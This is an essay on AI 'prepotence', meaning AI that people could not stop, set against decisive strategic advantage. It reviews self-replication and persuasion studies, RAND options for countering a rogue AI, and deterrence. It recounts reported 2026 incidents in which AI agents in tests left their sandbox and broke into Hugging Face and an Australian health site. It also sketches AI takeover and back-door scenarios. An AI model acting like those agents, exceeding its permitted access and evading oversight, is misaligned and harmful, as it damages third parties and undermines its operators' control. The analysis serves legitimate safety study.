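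Critch told the Future of Life Institute about an extreme version, in which tiny machines cover the planet and people suffocate from breathing in the machines or their exhaust. He found this less plausible than technological autonomy, partly because it might depend on advances in nanotechnology, but he did not hold a firm view.

The evidence from 2025 and 2026 concerns software that copies itself from one computer to another. The UK AI Security Institute tests models on simplified versions of skills this would require. On 11 tests, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two models exceeded 60% by summer 2025. The models were better at early stages, such as obtaining money and computing power, than at later ones, such as keeping a copy running.

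The Institute judged in December 2025 that models were unlikely to replicate themselves in real conditions, where they would have to complete several steps in a row undetected. It had also seen no evidence of a model spontaneously trying to replicate. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) later reported that several models completed the whole process on vulnerable test machines, and that their copies then repeated it. So the weakness at later stages is less reassuring than it was. But an experiment on test machines cannot measure how long copies would last if companies and governments around the world were trying to remove them.

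Spreading would also meet only part of the definition of prepotence. A million copies of a program might be impossible to eradicate and still leave the Earth's land, sea and air as they were. To meet the impact condition, the copies would have to use their computers for something more, such as directing factories or persuading people to act for them. In the virus analogy, copying itself destroys the host, because each new virus is made of the host's material. Software mostly uses computers and electricity that people have already supplied, so copying it does not directly cause a similar physical change.

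### Keeping opponents divided

The remaining ability is social acumen, which Critch and Krueger describe as the ability to manipulate nations into giving up control of their resources, either suddenly or gradually. As evidence that words can have effects on this scale, they cite the Holocaust, which one man's speeches and writings did much to bring about during a period of political unrest. The example illustrates well how much destruction persuasion can cause when it gives someone control of a state, but it illustrates prepotence less well because other states defeated the regime.

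Critch described a more complete case to the Future of Life Institute, in which an AI system gives such convincing speeches that it wins public office. It then negotiates agreements between nations until so many governments have a stake in its plans that opposing it would bring large losses. Whenever its opponents start to organise, it approaches some of them with a threat, an offer or a rumour, and the alliance breaks up.

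How many people the system in this story must win over depends on how many could stop it without the others' help. Suppose there are ten governments, and the AI has an independent 10% chance of winning over each one. If all ten must act together to stop the AI, it needs to win over only one, and the chance of winning over at least one is about 65%. If any single government could stop it, the AI must win over all ten, and the chance of that is one in ten billion. Social acumen is therefore most dangerous where control of an AI system depends on broad agreement, and much less dangerous where many separate groups could each shut it down.

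Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested AI's persuasive ability directly in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, running four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with either a person or an AI model arguing for it, without knowing which, and then rated it again. The researchers measured each persuader's effect against a control group that chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

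| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of an online panel | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, spent about eight hours on paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Hackenburg and colleagues then let 43 of them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. After this coaching, the AI still led them by about 4 points. In the first two experiments, no human persuader had an estimated effect as large as the AI's.

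The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. It averaged 294 words per message and replied almost instantly, whereas the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. Persuaders who made more factual claims also changed people's minds more, and inaccurate claims were about as effective as accurate ones.

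In the fourth experiment, participants could donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked to an AI gave about 21 pence more than the control group, while those who had talked to professional canvassers gave about 7 pence more. But when the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months after the original appeal.

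This is strong evidence that AI can change individual opinions in a text conversation, but Critch's case requires much more. The participants had agreed to join paid studies, and the policy conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. A head of government has advisers and may never read a message from an unfamiliar system. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that identity checks can keep persuaders away from their targets, and that a message's reach can matter more than its persuasiveness. An official who suspected manipulation could also insist on short, slow exchanges, which removed the AI's advantage in the experiment.

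States also act on their interests, and they can agree with an argument without acting on it. Critch's AI would have to bargain and threaten as well as argue, and the experiments did not test bargaining or threats. It would also have to keep its opponents divided for as long as they wanted to stop it, so an effect that mostly disappears within months would not be enough unless the AI could renew it. Hackenburg and colleagues do not know whether the effects of repeated conversations would accumulate. Rival groups might also have their own persuasive AI systems, which could help hold a coalition together as well as break one up.

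But an AI would not need to persuade a whole state if a few people controlled the means of stopping it. Hackenburg and colleagues mention that AI systems might sway their auditors. Their experiments did not include auditors, who would have training and a reason to be suspicious, but persuading an auditor is more like a one-to-one text conversation than winning an election is.

### From separate abilities to an unstoppable system

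According to the UK AI Security Institute, a model that can't perform all the component tasks in its replication tests probably can't replicate on its own, but a model that passes every test might still fail at the complete process. The tests therefore provide stronger evidence that a model can't replicate than that it can, and the evidence that it can't weakens as scores rise.

Suppose that an attempt has four independent stages, and a system has a 60% chance of completing each one. The whole attempt then succeeds about 13% of the time, but a system that could make 20 independent attempts would have about a 94% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, because a failure may alert people, who can then block the next attempt, or the same obstacle may defeat all of them. How much a rising score on the individual stages matters therefore depends on whether the system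 can fail and try again.

The time horizon, the replication tests and the persuasion experiments measure how well an AI system can complete tasks, copy itself and persuade strangers. Prepotence also depends on what humanity could do in response if it took the threat seriously, which none of these measurements covers.

Critch and Krueger treat each of the three abilities as a possible source of prepotence by itself, so the lack of a system strong in all three does not show that AI is safe. One ability can also make up for the lack of another. A system with no robots might persuade or pay people to do its physical work, and one that was poor at persuasion might not need it if it could make copies of itself faster than anyone could remove them.

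A system might become unstoppable without being exceptional in any of the three areas. Critch told the Future of Life Institute that a major way for AI to become prepotent is by becoming intertwined with people's lives, as electricity has. People's dependence on the AI would then be the obstacle to stopping it.

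## Could people stop a widely deployed AI system today?

People could almost certainly stop any AI system in use today if everyone running it agreed to turn it off. The leading models run in data centres that depend on human staff and outside electricity, and the companies running them can shut them down. Other models are harder to withdraw because their developers have published the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), so anyone can run a copy. Nobody could find every copy, but everyone who has one could delete it. So even a model that its developer can't recall doesn't meet the unstoppability condition.

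Real people would have more to do than the holders in this example, who already agree. Somebody would have to notice that something is wrong and find the system responsible. Whoever controls that system would have to agree to stop it and then shut it down, and everyone who relied on it would have to manage without it.

Critch and Krueger suppose that people suddenly and unanimously agree to end the change an AI system is causing. This removes the problem of reaching agreement and most of the problem of noticing the change, since people can't agree to end a change they are unaware of. It also assumes that people are willing to accept the harm a shutdown would cause, though a hospital that loses power still loses patients even if its staff were willing. Locating the system remains difficult, because people can agree that a change must end without knowing what is causing it. Carrying out the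 shutdown is also still difficult, even if people have agreed on a joint plan.

People might fail to stop a system even if it isn't yet prepotent. For example, they might be able to shut it down in its first month but not notice it until the third, when it might already have become prepotent.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out tasks on computers by themselves) escaped from a test at OpenAI and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could find and exploit security flaws, and had turned off some of their safeguards to see their full ability. The agents were looking for material that would help them pass the test. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

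| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team saw agents using the internet without permission. |
| 27 June | An alert led OpenAI's staff to suspicious activity by agents in a test. They let the test continue. |
| 5 July | OpenAI discovered that agents had taken control of an internal service, and took it offline. |
| 7–8 July | OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests, and agents reached the internet again. |
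| 11–13 July | Agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack without knowing whose model was behind it. |
| 19 July | Another alert led OpenAI to begin stopping the tests. |
| 20 July | OpenAI connected its agents to the attack, told Hugging Face, and blocked the test from running. |
| 21 July | OpenAI announced that its models were responsible. |
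| 23 July | OpenAI's staff reported that they had shut down all work using the family of research models mainly involved. |
| 25 July | OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model and of models derived from it. |
| 29 July | OpenAI found and shut down one more version from the same family. |

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion quickly and, according to the blogger Dubach, cut off the agents' access on 13 July. This protected Hugging Face, but the company could not turn off the agents because they were running on another company's computers. OpenAI could have turned them off, but it took a week to connect them to the intrusion. On 19 July, agents were still breaking into OpenAI's own systems.

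OpenAI made the connection partly by chance. The alert on 19 July concerned activity inside OpenAI, and staff found login credentials belonging to Hugging Face users only while investigating it. Hugging Face recognised two that it had already replaced because of the attack. By then it had reported an unknown attacker to the police. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes that OpenAI's announcement came five days after Hugging Face's.

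Locating the source would matter even more if governments had to respond. In *Infinite Potential*, an exercise by the American research organisation RAND, participants played senior US security officials facing a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Identifying the attacker emerged as a key need, because it would shape the international response. A government that blamed the wrong country might retaliate against it while the agents continued their attack.

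OpenAI's weakest step was noticing the problem, which required staff to understand the significance of what they saw. Staff had seen agents misusing the internet more than six weeks before the break-in. When an alert led them to the agents again in June, the employees on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. Leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp why it mattered that the agents were communicating with one another. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on, and OpenAI accepts that some of them could have led to an earlier response.

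Once OpenAI understood the problem, stopping the agents was fairly easy. Its staff began ending the tests about five and a half hours after the alert on 19 July. OpenAI paused training and use on 25 July, almost two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face had ended, so the pause served to prevent another attack. It also moved the model's weights into restricted storage. This was possible because only a few of its employees used the model, and OpenAI had not released it. Even so, staff needed four more days to find the last version. If thousands of people had held copies, no single company could have imposed such a pause.

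### Two months unnoticed in Australia

Detection took much longer when an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics website for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. During an internal test, OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the breach from emails and messages the Australian government released to parliament.

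The agent first tried and failed to get private data from another government body. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it broke into the Medicare site and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past test and training runs. On 10 September OpenAI emailed an address where the public can report security flaws. Officials first saw the message about 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email.

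OpenAI took up to 54 days to discover what its agent had done, and another 29 to tell the Australian government. It said it had spent those 29 days validating and investigating the facts, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. The government hadn't noticed the breach itself. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would examine why its systems had missed it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

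The delay did little damage in this case. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records, deleted anything or kept its access to the site, so there was probably nothing left to stop by the time anyone noticed. But a process that doubled in size every week would be more than 200 times larger after 54 days. To deal with something like Critch's self-building factories, people would need to find out about them sooner than a review of old records would allow.

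Both incidents fall far short of prepotence. The agents took data from some computers but had no transformative effect on the world. They were trying to finish assigned tasks, and OpenAI could turn them off without disrupting a service that people relied on. The incidents are good evidence that a company can stop a model that only it runs, and that it may be slow to realise it needs to, but they are weak evidence about whether people could stop an AI that many run and depend on.

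### What if ordinary methods failed?

OpenAI and Hugging Face stopped the agents by ordinary methods such as replacing passwords, closing accounts and ending tests. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, RAND scientist Vermeer (2025) considers what a government could do in a much worse situation, in which a rogue AI has spread around the world, can function without human maintainers, and is about to cause a catastrophe. He assesses three responses that might have global reach and that the United States might carry out alone at short notice.

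The most destructive is to explode nuclear weapons at high altitude. Each explosion would produce an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that can damage electronics on the ground. Vermeer estimates that one explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres. The Earth has about 150 million square kilometres of land, so the number of explosions needed to cover a tenth of it would be

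0.1 × 150,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 150

Nobody knows how many computers this would disable. A windowless building with metal siding weakens the pulse tenfold, and large data centres may have similar protection. The pulses might do more damage to power grids, which would deprive people as well as the AI of electricity. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the explosions for the start of a war and retaliate. Vermeer doubts the option is viable and says cutting power to particular data centres would probably be better where people could identify the right ones.

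Shutting down the internet would be less violent. The aim would be to slow the AI's spread and keep its copies from coordinating, and Vermeer considers three ways to do it:

- The largest network operators could stop announcing the routes by which data reaches them. If they all did so at once, nearly the whole internet would become unreachable. But most of them are probably outside the United States.
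- The United States could shut down the 13 root servers at the top of the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run them, nine with headquarters in the United States and the others in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. Most lookups would fail after about a day, once other computers' stored records had expired.
- People could physically disconnect the buildings where networks exchange traffic, and the cables under the sea. There are over a thousand such buildings and more than 600 active or planned cables, too many to disable them all. But disabling the 10 to 20 most important exchanges and some key groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic.

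Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI. People would then have to remove it from the world's computers without using the internet to organise the work. They would also have to cope with disruption to banking, traffic control, public safety and the control systems of essential industries.

The remaining option is to release other AI programs. One kind would copy itself widely and use up the computing power that the rogue AI needs, while another would search for the rogue AI and delete it. Vermeer considers these programs more likely to work and less destructive than the other options, but they are still speculative. Their makers might lose control of them, and strict limits to prevent this might leave them too weak to defeat the rogue AI. They would have the advantage that people could give them whole data centres to work with.

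Vermeer concludes that existing technical tools may not be effective against an AI that has already spread worldwide. This does not mean that any present AI is prepotent, because he assumes an AI far more capable than today's. He also considers a country acting alone, whereas Critch and Krueger ask what people could do if they all agreed.

International agreement would remove several of the obstacles Vermeer describes, because other nuclear powers would not retaliate and network operators abroad would cooperate. It would also give people better options than the ones he assesses. He leaves out measures such as cutting the power to data centres because each works only locally, but if every operator in the world took such a measure, the combined effect would be global. He recommends that governments plan with their partners before a crisis, partly to make rapid local responses possible.

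Agreement would not make an electromagnetic pulse penetrate a shielded building, or keep a hospital running after its electricity failed.

### Giving up electricity

An off switch may work but be too harmful to use. If operators closed every power station, water pumps would stop, refrigerated food would spoil, and many people would die. Giving up electricity would be ruinous, but Critch thinks humanity could probably do it.

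That is hard to reconcile with his view that a similar dependence on AI could make it prepotent. If people could give up electricity, they could presumably give up an AI they depended on just as much, so that AI would not be prepotent. Dependence can make an AI prepotent only if people depend on it more than they do on electricity, or if the AI leaves them less time to adapt.

The time available to replace an AI system can matter more than how heavily people depend on it. Suppose that AI systems manage a hypothetical country's food supply, that its cities hold enough food for 10 days, and that people would need 30 days to organise deliveries themselves. If they turned the AI off today, they would have 20 days without food. They could avoid this by taking over one region at a time and turning off the AI in each region once human deliveries were working there. This gradual withdrawal is possible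 if the AI is doing no urgent harm, but it would be useless if the AI would do something irreversible within a week. People could therefore be able to live without an AI and still be unable to stop it in time.

Dependence can also grow even if the AI doesn't change. As drivers and warehouse managers retire and firms throw away the old equipment, the 30 days become a year.

People may treat a shutdown that would cause serious harm as impossible because they never choose it. In practice the result may be the same, since the AI keeps running either way. But people can reduce the harm by preparing for it. Vermeer says that shutting down the internet would cause massive harm unless people first made essential services more resilient. A country could likewise store more food or train people to run deliveries without AI. Neither would help if people had no way to turn the AI off.

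The internet is harder to switch off than a power station because it has no single owner who could shut it down. According to Vermeer, it consists of about 200,000 separately managed networks, with few if any central points of failure. If all the operators agreed, each could disconnect its own network, so the lack of an owner would not make the internet unstoppable in Critch and Krueger's sense. Without such agreement, the first operator to disconnect would lose its customers and barely affect the other networks. An AI technology run by thousands of firms would be hard to stop for the same reason, even if each firm had a working off switch.

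People still depend on AI much less than they depend on electricity. Most workplaces managed without large language models as recently as 2022, and many of the people who did the work then could do it again.

Computer security may be an exception, because defenders increasingly use AI to stop other AI. Hugging Face detected the July attack with the help of a language model, then used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the usual days. Safeguards on the commercial models it tried first blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a model with published weights that it could run on its own computers. If people had responded to the attack by turning off every AI system, they would have lost a tool they needed to investigate it.

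## How does prepotence differ from a decisive strategic advantage?

Writers on AI risk distinguish prepotence from a decisive strategic advantage, which is the ability to dominate everyone else. The commanders of an army that no enemy could defeat have a decisive strategic advantage, but they may still be able to order the army home. A runaway machine that transformed the Earth would be prepotent if no human could stop it.

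The older term, "decisive strategic advantage" (DSA), comes from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom defines a project as having a DSA if its technological and other advantages are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo quotes this definition in his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* and explains it roughly as the ability to take over the world.

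### From a lead to a single ruler

Bostrom needs the concept of a decisive strategic advantage to explain how a very intelligent machine could lead to a disaster. He thinks that one AI project might produce a superintelligence before its rivals had anything comparable. He also holds that a system's intelligence and its final goals can vary independently (the orthogonality thesis), so a superintelligence would not necessarily care about people. But other powers might be able to contain a superintelligence with a harmful goal unless it had a decisive strategic advantage.

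The system could then form what Bostrom calls a singleton, a world order with only one effective decision-maker at the highest level. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) quotes a fuller definition from Bostrom, which adds that the decision-maker can prevent any threat to its own supremacy. A democratic world government could also be a singleton if no state or movement could challenge it.

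An actor with a decisive strategic advantage might never use it. For four years after the Second World War, only the United States had nuclear weapons. It did not attack the Soviet Union, and in 1946 it proposed putting nuclear technology under international control. According to Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, the plan collapsed because Stalin saw that America's allies could outvote his own. The United States probably could not have dominated the world even if it had tried, since it had few bombs at first and the Soviet Union had just survived an enormous invasion. But the example shows that a country with a great military lead can choose restraint.

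Bostrom thinks an AI might be less restrained. People hesitate to stake everything they own on an even chance of doubling it, because losing a fortune would hurt them more than a second fortune would help. An AI that valued resources strictly in proportion to their amount would see no difference between taking this bet and refusing it. If its chance of winning rose to 51%, it would expect to end up with

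0.51 × 2 + 0.49 × 0 = 1.02

times what it had, so it would accept. Dialogue Review reports his view that many of the factors that keep people from exploiting a decisive advantage would not apply to artificial systems. Whether a real AI would value resources this way depends on how its makers built it.

### Whose power, and over whom?

A decisive strategic advantage belongs to an actor, such as a state, a company or a single AI, that could win and is unified enough to act on its advantage. Prepotence is a property of an AI system or technology, which could have thousands of competing owners or none.

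A decisive strategic advantage must hold over every rival, human or machine, whereas a prepotent AI only has to be unstoppable by people. Suppose two AI systems obey nobody, each is transforming a different half of the world, and neither can defeat the other. If people can't stop either, both are prepotent, but neither has a decisive strategic advantage. If people controlled one of the systems and could use it to stop the other, the other would not be prepotent.

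Both properties depend on how strong the opposition is. The Effective Altruism Forum entry *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology that would have let someone dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. It adds that dominating the world may be much harder than destroying it. A small group with a deadly enough virus might be able to kill everyone, but it could not govern them, and its threats would be useless against anyone who could strike first.

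An AI technology can be prepotent without governing, defeating or conquering anyone, because it might spread through purchases and contracts that people freely agreed to. A system with no aims could also be prepotent, though it is hard to see how it could dominate others in the usual sense of bending them to its will.

The two concepts also differ on unused power. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, draws on a tradition in political philosophy that defines power over others as the ability to make them do what they otherwise would not. He calls such power "domination" when it is illegitimate. On this view, a master who never gives an order still dominates his slaves, and an AI that could control people at will would dominate them even if it left them alone. A decisive strategic advantage is also an ability, and its holder has it before taking over anything. But an AI system is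 prepotent only if its deployment would actually transform the Earth.

Bales distinguishes AI takeover from two other ways AI could disempower people. A group of humans might use AI to seize power from everyone else, or AI might make the world so complicated that people could no longer understand or shape it. Bostrom's concept of a decisive strategic advantage fits both a takeover and a human seizure of power well, because each has a winner. A world too complicated for anyone to steer might have no winner, but it could still contain a prepotent technology if nobody could stop what the technology was doing to the planet.

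### Six cases

Neither property guarantees the other, as the following cases show. The reasons matter more than the verdicts, some of which depend on details the cases leave open.

| Case | Does anyone have a decisive strategic advantage? | Is the AI prepotent? |
|---|---|---|
| A state has obedient AI forces that no other country can resist. | Yes. The state could dominate the world. | No. The state's leaders could recall the forces. |
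| An AI seizes control of the world by itself. | Yes. The AI has it, and has used it. | Yes, if it then transforms the Earth. No human can overrule it. |
| A mindless machine copies itself faster than people can destroy the copies. | No. It can overrun the world but can't direct anyone. | Yes, if the copies change the Earth enough. |
| Rival automated firms run an economy that needs no people. | No. Each firm has competitors that it can't defeat. | Yes, if people can't stop the economy as a whole and it transforms the Earth. |
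| An AI could take over the world but will never do anything. | Yes. The ability is enough. | No. Its deployment transforms nothing. |
| An AI sells solar panels to every household, and people can refuse them. | No. The seller has customers but no power to compel them. | No. People could end the sales by agreeing not to buy. |

An actor can have a decisive strategic advantage without any AI being prepotent, as the examples of the state and the idle AI show. In the examples of the copying machine and the automated firms, an AI is prepotent but no one has such an advantage.

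The copying machine could cover every continent and resist removal without dominating the world in Bostrom's sense. His argument uses a decisive strategic advantage to explain how one decision-maker comes to rule, and a machine that makes no decisions about anyone can't rule. Someone might object that occupying the planet and resisting removal is domination in every sense that matters. Even then, the automated firms would still be a counterexample, because no single firm can overcome the others.

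The idle AI is harder to classify because the answer depends on what it would do later. If it would take over after waiting ten years, deploying it today would lead to a transformation that nobody could stop, so it would already be prepotent. Critch and Krueger's definition excludes it only if it would never use its absolute power, though most people would still want to know about such a machine. People watching an idle AI could not easily tell which kind they had.

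An AI that seizes control on its own might still not be prepotent, since it could govern everyone and leave the land, sea and air much as they were. On the looser reading of the impact condition, which requires only a transformative change, ending human government would probably be enough. On the stricter reading, the AI would have to use its power to change the physical environment.

For a decisive strategic advantage to result in prepotence, the advantage must come from AI, and somebody or something must use it to transform the Earth on the scale that the impact condition requires. Humans must also be unable to stop the transformation, including those who originally had the advantage. This last requirement adds a great deal if humans have the advantage but little if the AI itself has it, because an AI that could overcome all of humanity could presumably also resist being stopped.

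### Who could call off the army?

Suppose the state in the table has conquered every other country. Its AI-run forces patrol the conquered land while its AI-run industry strips it for metals. The people there can't stop any of this. But the state's cabinet could order the forces home and close the mines, so the AI is not prepotent.

This may seem a perverse result, since the cabinet has no wish to stop and everyone else is helpless. It follows from which groups each concept considers. In the notation used earlier, Can(G, T) means that a group of people G could stop or reverse the transformation T if all its members agreed. Let A be an actor, R any coalition of A's rivals, and Block(R, A) mean that R could prevent A from dominating the world. The symbol ∀R means "for every R". The central conditions are then:

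Decisive strategic advantage: ∃A ∀R ¬Block(R, A)

Unstoppability: ¬∃G Can(G, T)

R includes only the actor's rivals, so the cabinet's power to give orders doesn't count against its advantage. G can be any group of people, including the cabinet. Can(G, T) is false when G is the conquered people but true when G is the cabinet, so the AI is stoppable.

To meet the unstoppability condition, an AI must be one that humanity couldn't stop even if it briefly had, in effect, the unity of a singleton. Such unity would make humanity much more capable. *Superintelligence 8*, a summary of Bostrom's chapter on the powers that superintelligence might bring, reports his view that a patient, well-coordinated singleton without opponents could eventually take over much of the accessible universe with no more than human intelligence. So if a united humanity couldn't stop an AI, either the AI is very powerful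 or people have very little time.

A practical reason to treat the cabinet differently from a runaway machine is that, as long as someone can recall the forces, other people can try to persuade, bribe or overthrow that person, or wait for a better successor. These methods are unlikely to work against a well-defended dictatorship, but each has worked against some government. Nobody could recall a prepotent AI, so persuading or replacing the people in charge would not stop it.

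People could suffer as much under a tyrant with a decisive strategic advantage as under a prepotent AI. Even if an AI is not prepotent, its owners could use it to dominate everyone else, so a policy aimed only at preventing prepotence would permit a worldwide tyranny. Bostrom's concept of a decisive strategic advantage includes this danger because it is defined by the tyrant's power over other people.

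The group able to recall the forces might also be very small. Amadori and colleagues warn of "snap coups", in which whoever controls a superintelligent AI uses it to overturn the existing political or military authorities. For example, an engineer might use a hidden back door in the system to take over the state's forces and make them obey no one else. The forces would still not be prepotent, because the engineer could stop them. If the engineer then died without leaving anyone the password, the forces could immediately become prepotent.

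Much of the disagreement about superintelligence is over whether its owners could still stop it. Amadori and colleagues sort expert opinion into three "doctrines", two of which predict that AI will become overwhelmingly powerful quite soon. The dominance doctrine predicts that the first actor to build superintelligence will gain a decisive advantage over all others. The extinction doctrine predicts that humanity will lose control of superintelligence, and will probably die out or lose its power permanently. The two largely agree about how fast AI will progress and how capable it will become, and differ mainly because the dominance doctrine assumes that the system's operators will be able to control it. In the terms used here, the dominance doctrine predicts a decisive advantage without prepotence, while the extinction doctrine predicts prepotence, at least if the uncontrolled AI goes on to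 transform the Earth.

People who seek a decisive strategic advantage over their rivals could instead release a prepotent AI, which nobody could stop. Critch and Krueger describe a military or terrorist organisation that develops an unsurvivable AI in the mistaken hope of controlling it and threatening its enemies. They also imagine a group that is losing a race to develop AI and deploys its system in a desperate attempt to overthrow its competitors by force.

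### Might one winner emerge anyway?

A defender of the concept of decisive strategic advantage could say that it explains more than prepotence, because it comes with Bostrom's account of how an AI with a goal would win control. According to *Superintelligence 8*, his takeover scenario ends with the AI carrying out its plan openly, perhaps starting by killing people to remove opposition. Researchers can use such an account to predict that an AI seeking control might hide its abilities until it was ready, and they can test for this. They could not derive that prediction from the definition of prepotence.

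This advantage disappears with a mindless copying machine or a market, because neither plans to take over. But the defender could reply that a market with many AI systems would not continue to have many. If competition eventually produced one winner, a theory about winners would cover that case too.

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argues that such an advantage could arise even if AI developed fairly gradually. Many people had told him otherwise, because they expected AI to spread as industry did, among many projects that trade with one another and steal one another's technology. As Kokotajlo paraphrases their view, there will always be other AIs only slightly less powerful than the leader, and coalitions will form to counterbalance it.

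By a "soft takeoff" he means roughly a change like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. At that speed, even a short lead could matter a lot. Suppose a country 30 years ahead of its rivals in industrial technology could have conquered them. If progress were 10 times faster, a three-year lead would equal the same amount of progress, and if it were 100 times faster, a lead of less than four months would. A leading project might also extend its lead by keeping its discoveries secret while learning from everyone else's.

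The comparison has weaknesses. Faster progress may also help the followers, who could copy in a few weeks what once took them years, so a three-year lead might be much harder to keep than it used to be. Better weapons may also not be enough without the economy that supports them. If the Germany of 1939 had been sent back to 1910, its aircraft would have outclassed everyone else's, but it would have lost the foreign trade its factories depended on.

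Kokotajlo described the post as an argument by historical analogy that was at best one argument among many. A few months later he decided that one of its key arguments was "importantly flawed". In his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* he explained the flaw, offered an improved version, and advised against including the original in a review of the posts of 2019. So the post is weak evidence that one AI project would win. This doesn't mean that none could, since the opposing view also relies on a comparison with the Industrial Revolution.

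Even if a contest among AI systems must end with one winner, people might lose control long before it does. Suppose ten automated firms compete, and in year 5 people lose the ability to stop the economy these firms form. In year 25, one firm defeats the rest. The technology would be prepotent for 20 years before anyone had a decisive strategic advantage. During that time, someone watching for a dominant firm would see evenly matched competitors and conclude that all was well, even though people could no longer stop them.

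A government that won the contest and kept control of its AI would have a decisive strategic advantage, but its AI would not be prepotent. The prediction that one actor will win therefore leaves open whether people will still be able to stop what AI is doing, during the contest or after it.

### Deterrence needs someone to deter

The difference between the concepts affects what governments can do, because a threat works only on someone who can respond to it. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that states can deter one another from trying to dominate the world with AI. They reason that a state's bid for superintelligence would endanger its rivals whether the state kept control of the AI or lost it, so the rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded.

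Hendrycks and colleagues call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The rivals would begin by spying on the project. They could then secretly corrupt its training data or make its chips fail more often. If that failed, they could openly attack the computers that run its power and cooling systems, then bomb the data centres or threaten the state's other assets. Hendrycks and colleagues think a state would struggle to protect itself. Burying a data centre deep underground would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and would raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and the project would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff.

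A simple calculation illustrates why this might work. Suppose that an AI project would cost a state 20 units and bring it 100 if it succeeded, and that rivals would manage to sabotage it nine times out of ten. The state's expected return would be

0.1 × 100 − 20 = −10

so it would do better not to start. If sabotage succeeded only half the time, the expected return would be 30, and the state would go ahead. The figures are invented, but they show that deterrence depends on rivals being able to find the project and damage it reliably. Nobody has tested whether they could. The strategy is also dangerous, because fear of another country's dominance can lead to war. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that Bertrand Russell, normally a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union.

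The calculation assumes that a government has made a choice it could reverse. A machine that copies itself mindlessly can't weigh costs and benefits, so threatening it would achieve nothing. People could still use force to destroy the copies, but this would work only if the machine was not yet prepotent.

The economy of automated firms is a harder case still, because no one in it is trying to take over. Hendrycks and colleagues describe how control could erode as companies that let AI make their decisions outperform those that don't. The others would have to follow, and eventually society could depend on the AI so heavily that it could hardly switch it off. This would happen through "a series of small, apparently sensible decisions", each of which saves somebody time or money.

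A state that wanted to prevent this would have trouble deciding whom to threaten, because its own companies would be making the same decisions as its rival's. If it sabotaged one foreign firm, that firm's customers would switch to another that also used AI. It could hardly threaten to bomb every company that replaced a manager with AI, and nobody would believe the threat if it did. No single decision would be serious enough to justify an attack, even if the decisions together were.

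Hendrycks and colleagues also advise states to distinguish destabilising AI projects from acceptable ones, so that they do not attack data centres that only serve consumers. This is sensible if the danger is a bid for dominance, because indiscriminate attacks would cause enormous harm and might start a war. But people's dependence on AI would grow through ordinary commercial services, so a policy that spares those services does not address this route to prepotence.

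Deterrence could block some other routes. If a state set AI to work on improving AI without human involvement, it might lose control of the result, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to sabotage such a project for that reason alone. They also mention off-switches that several states would operate jointly. These are closer to what Critch and Krueger ask for, because they keep at least one group of people able to stop the AI, whatever the AI or its owner is trying to do. For the gradual loss of control, Hendrycks and colleagues rely on other measures, including laws that constrain AI agents and policies to soften the effects of automation. Their strategy therefore covers an AI danger that has no culprit, but deterrence, its main idea, does little against that danger.

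### A first AI that prevents all others

Some people respond to the danger of many AI systems by arguing that, if others will soon copy any powerful AI, the first one should be powerful enough to stop anyone from making another. This is a plan to deliberately gain a decisive strategic advantage and use it to form a singleton. Critch told the Future of Life Institute that the argument is logically valid, but that "politically and socially, I think it's crazy".

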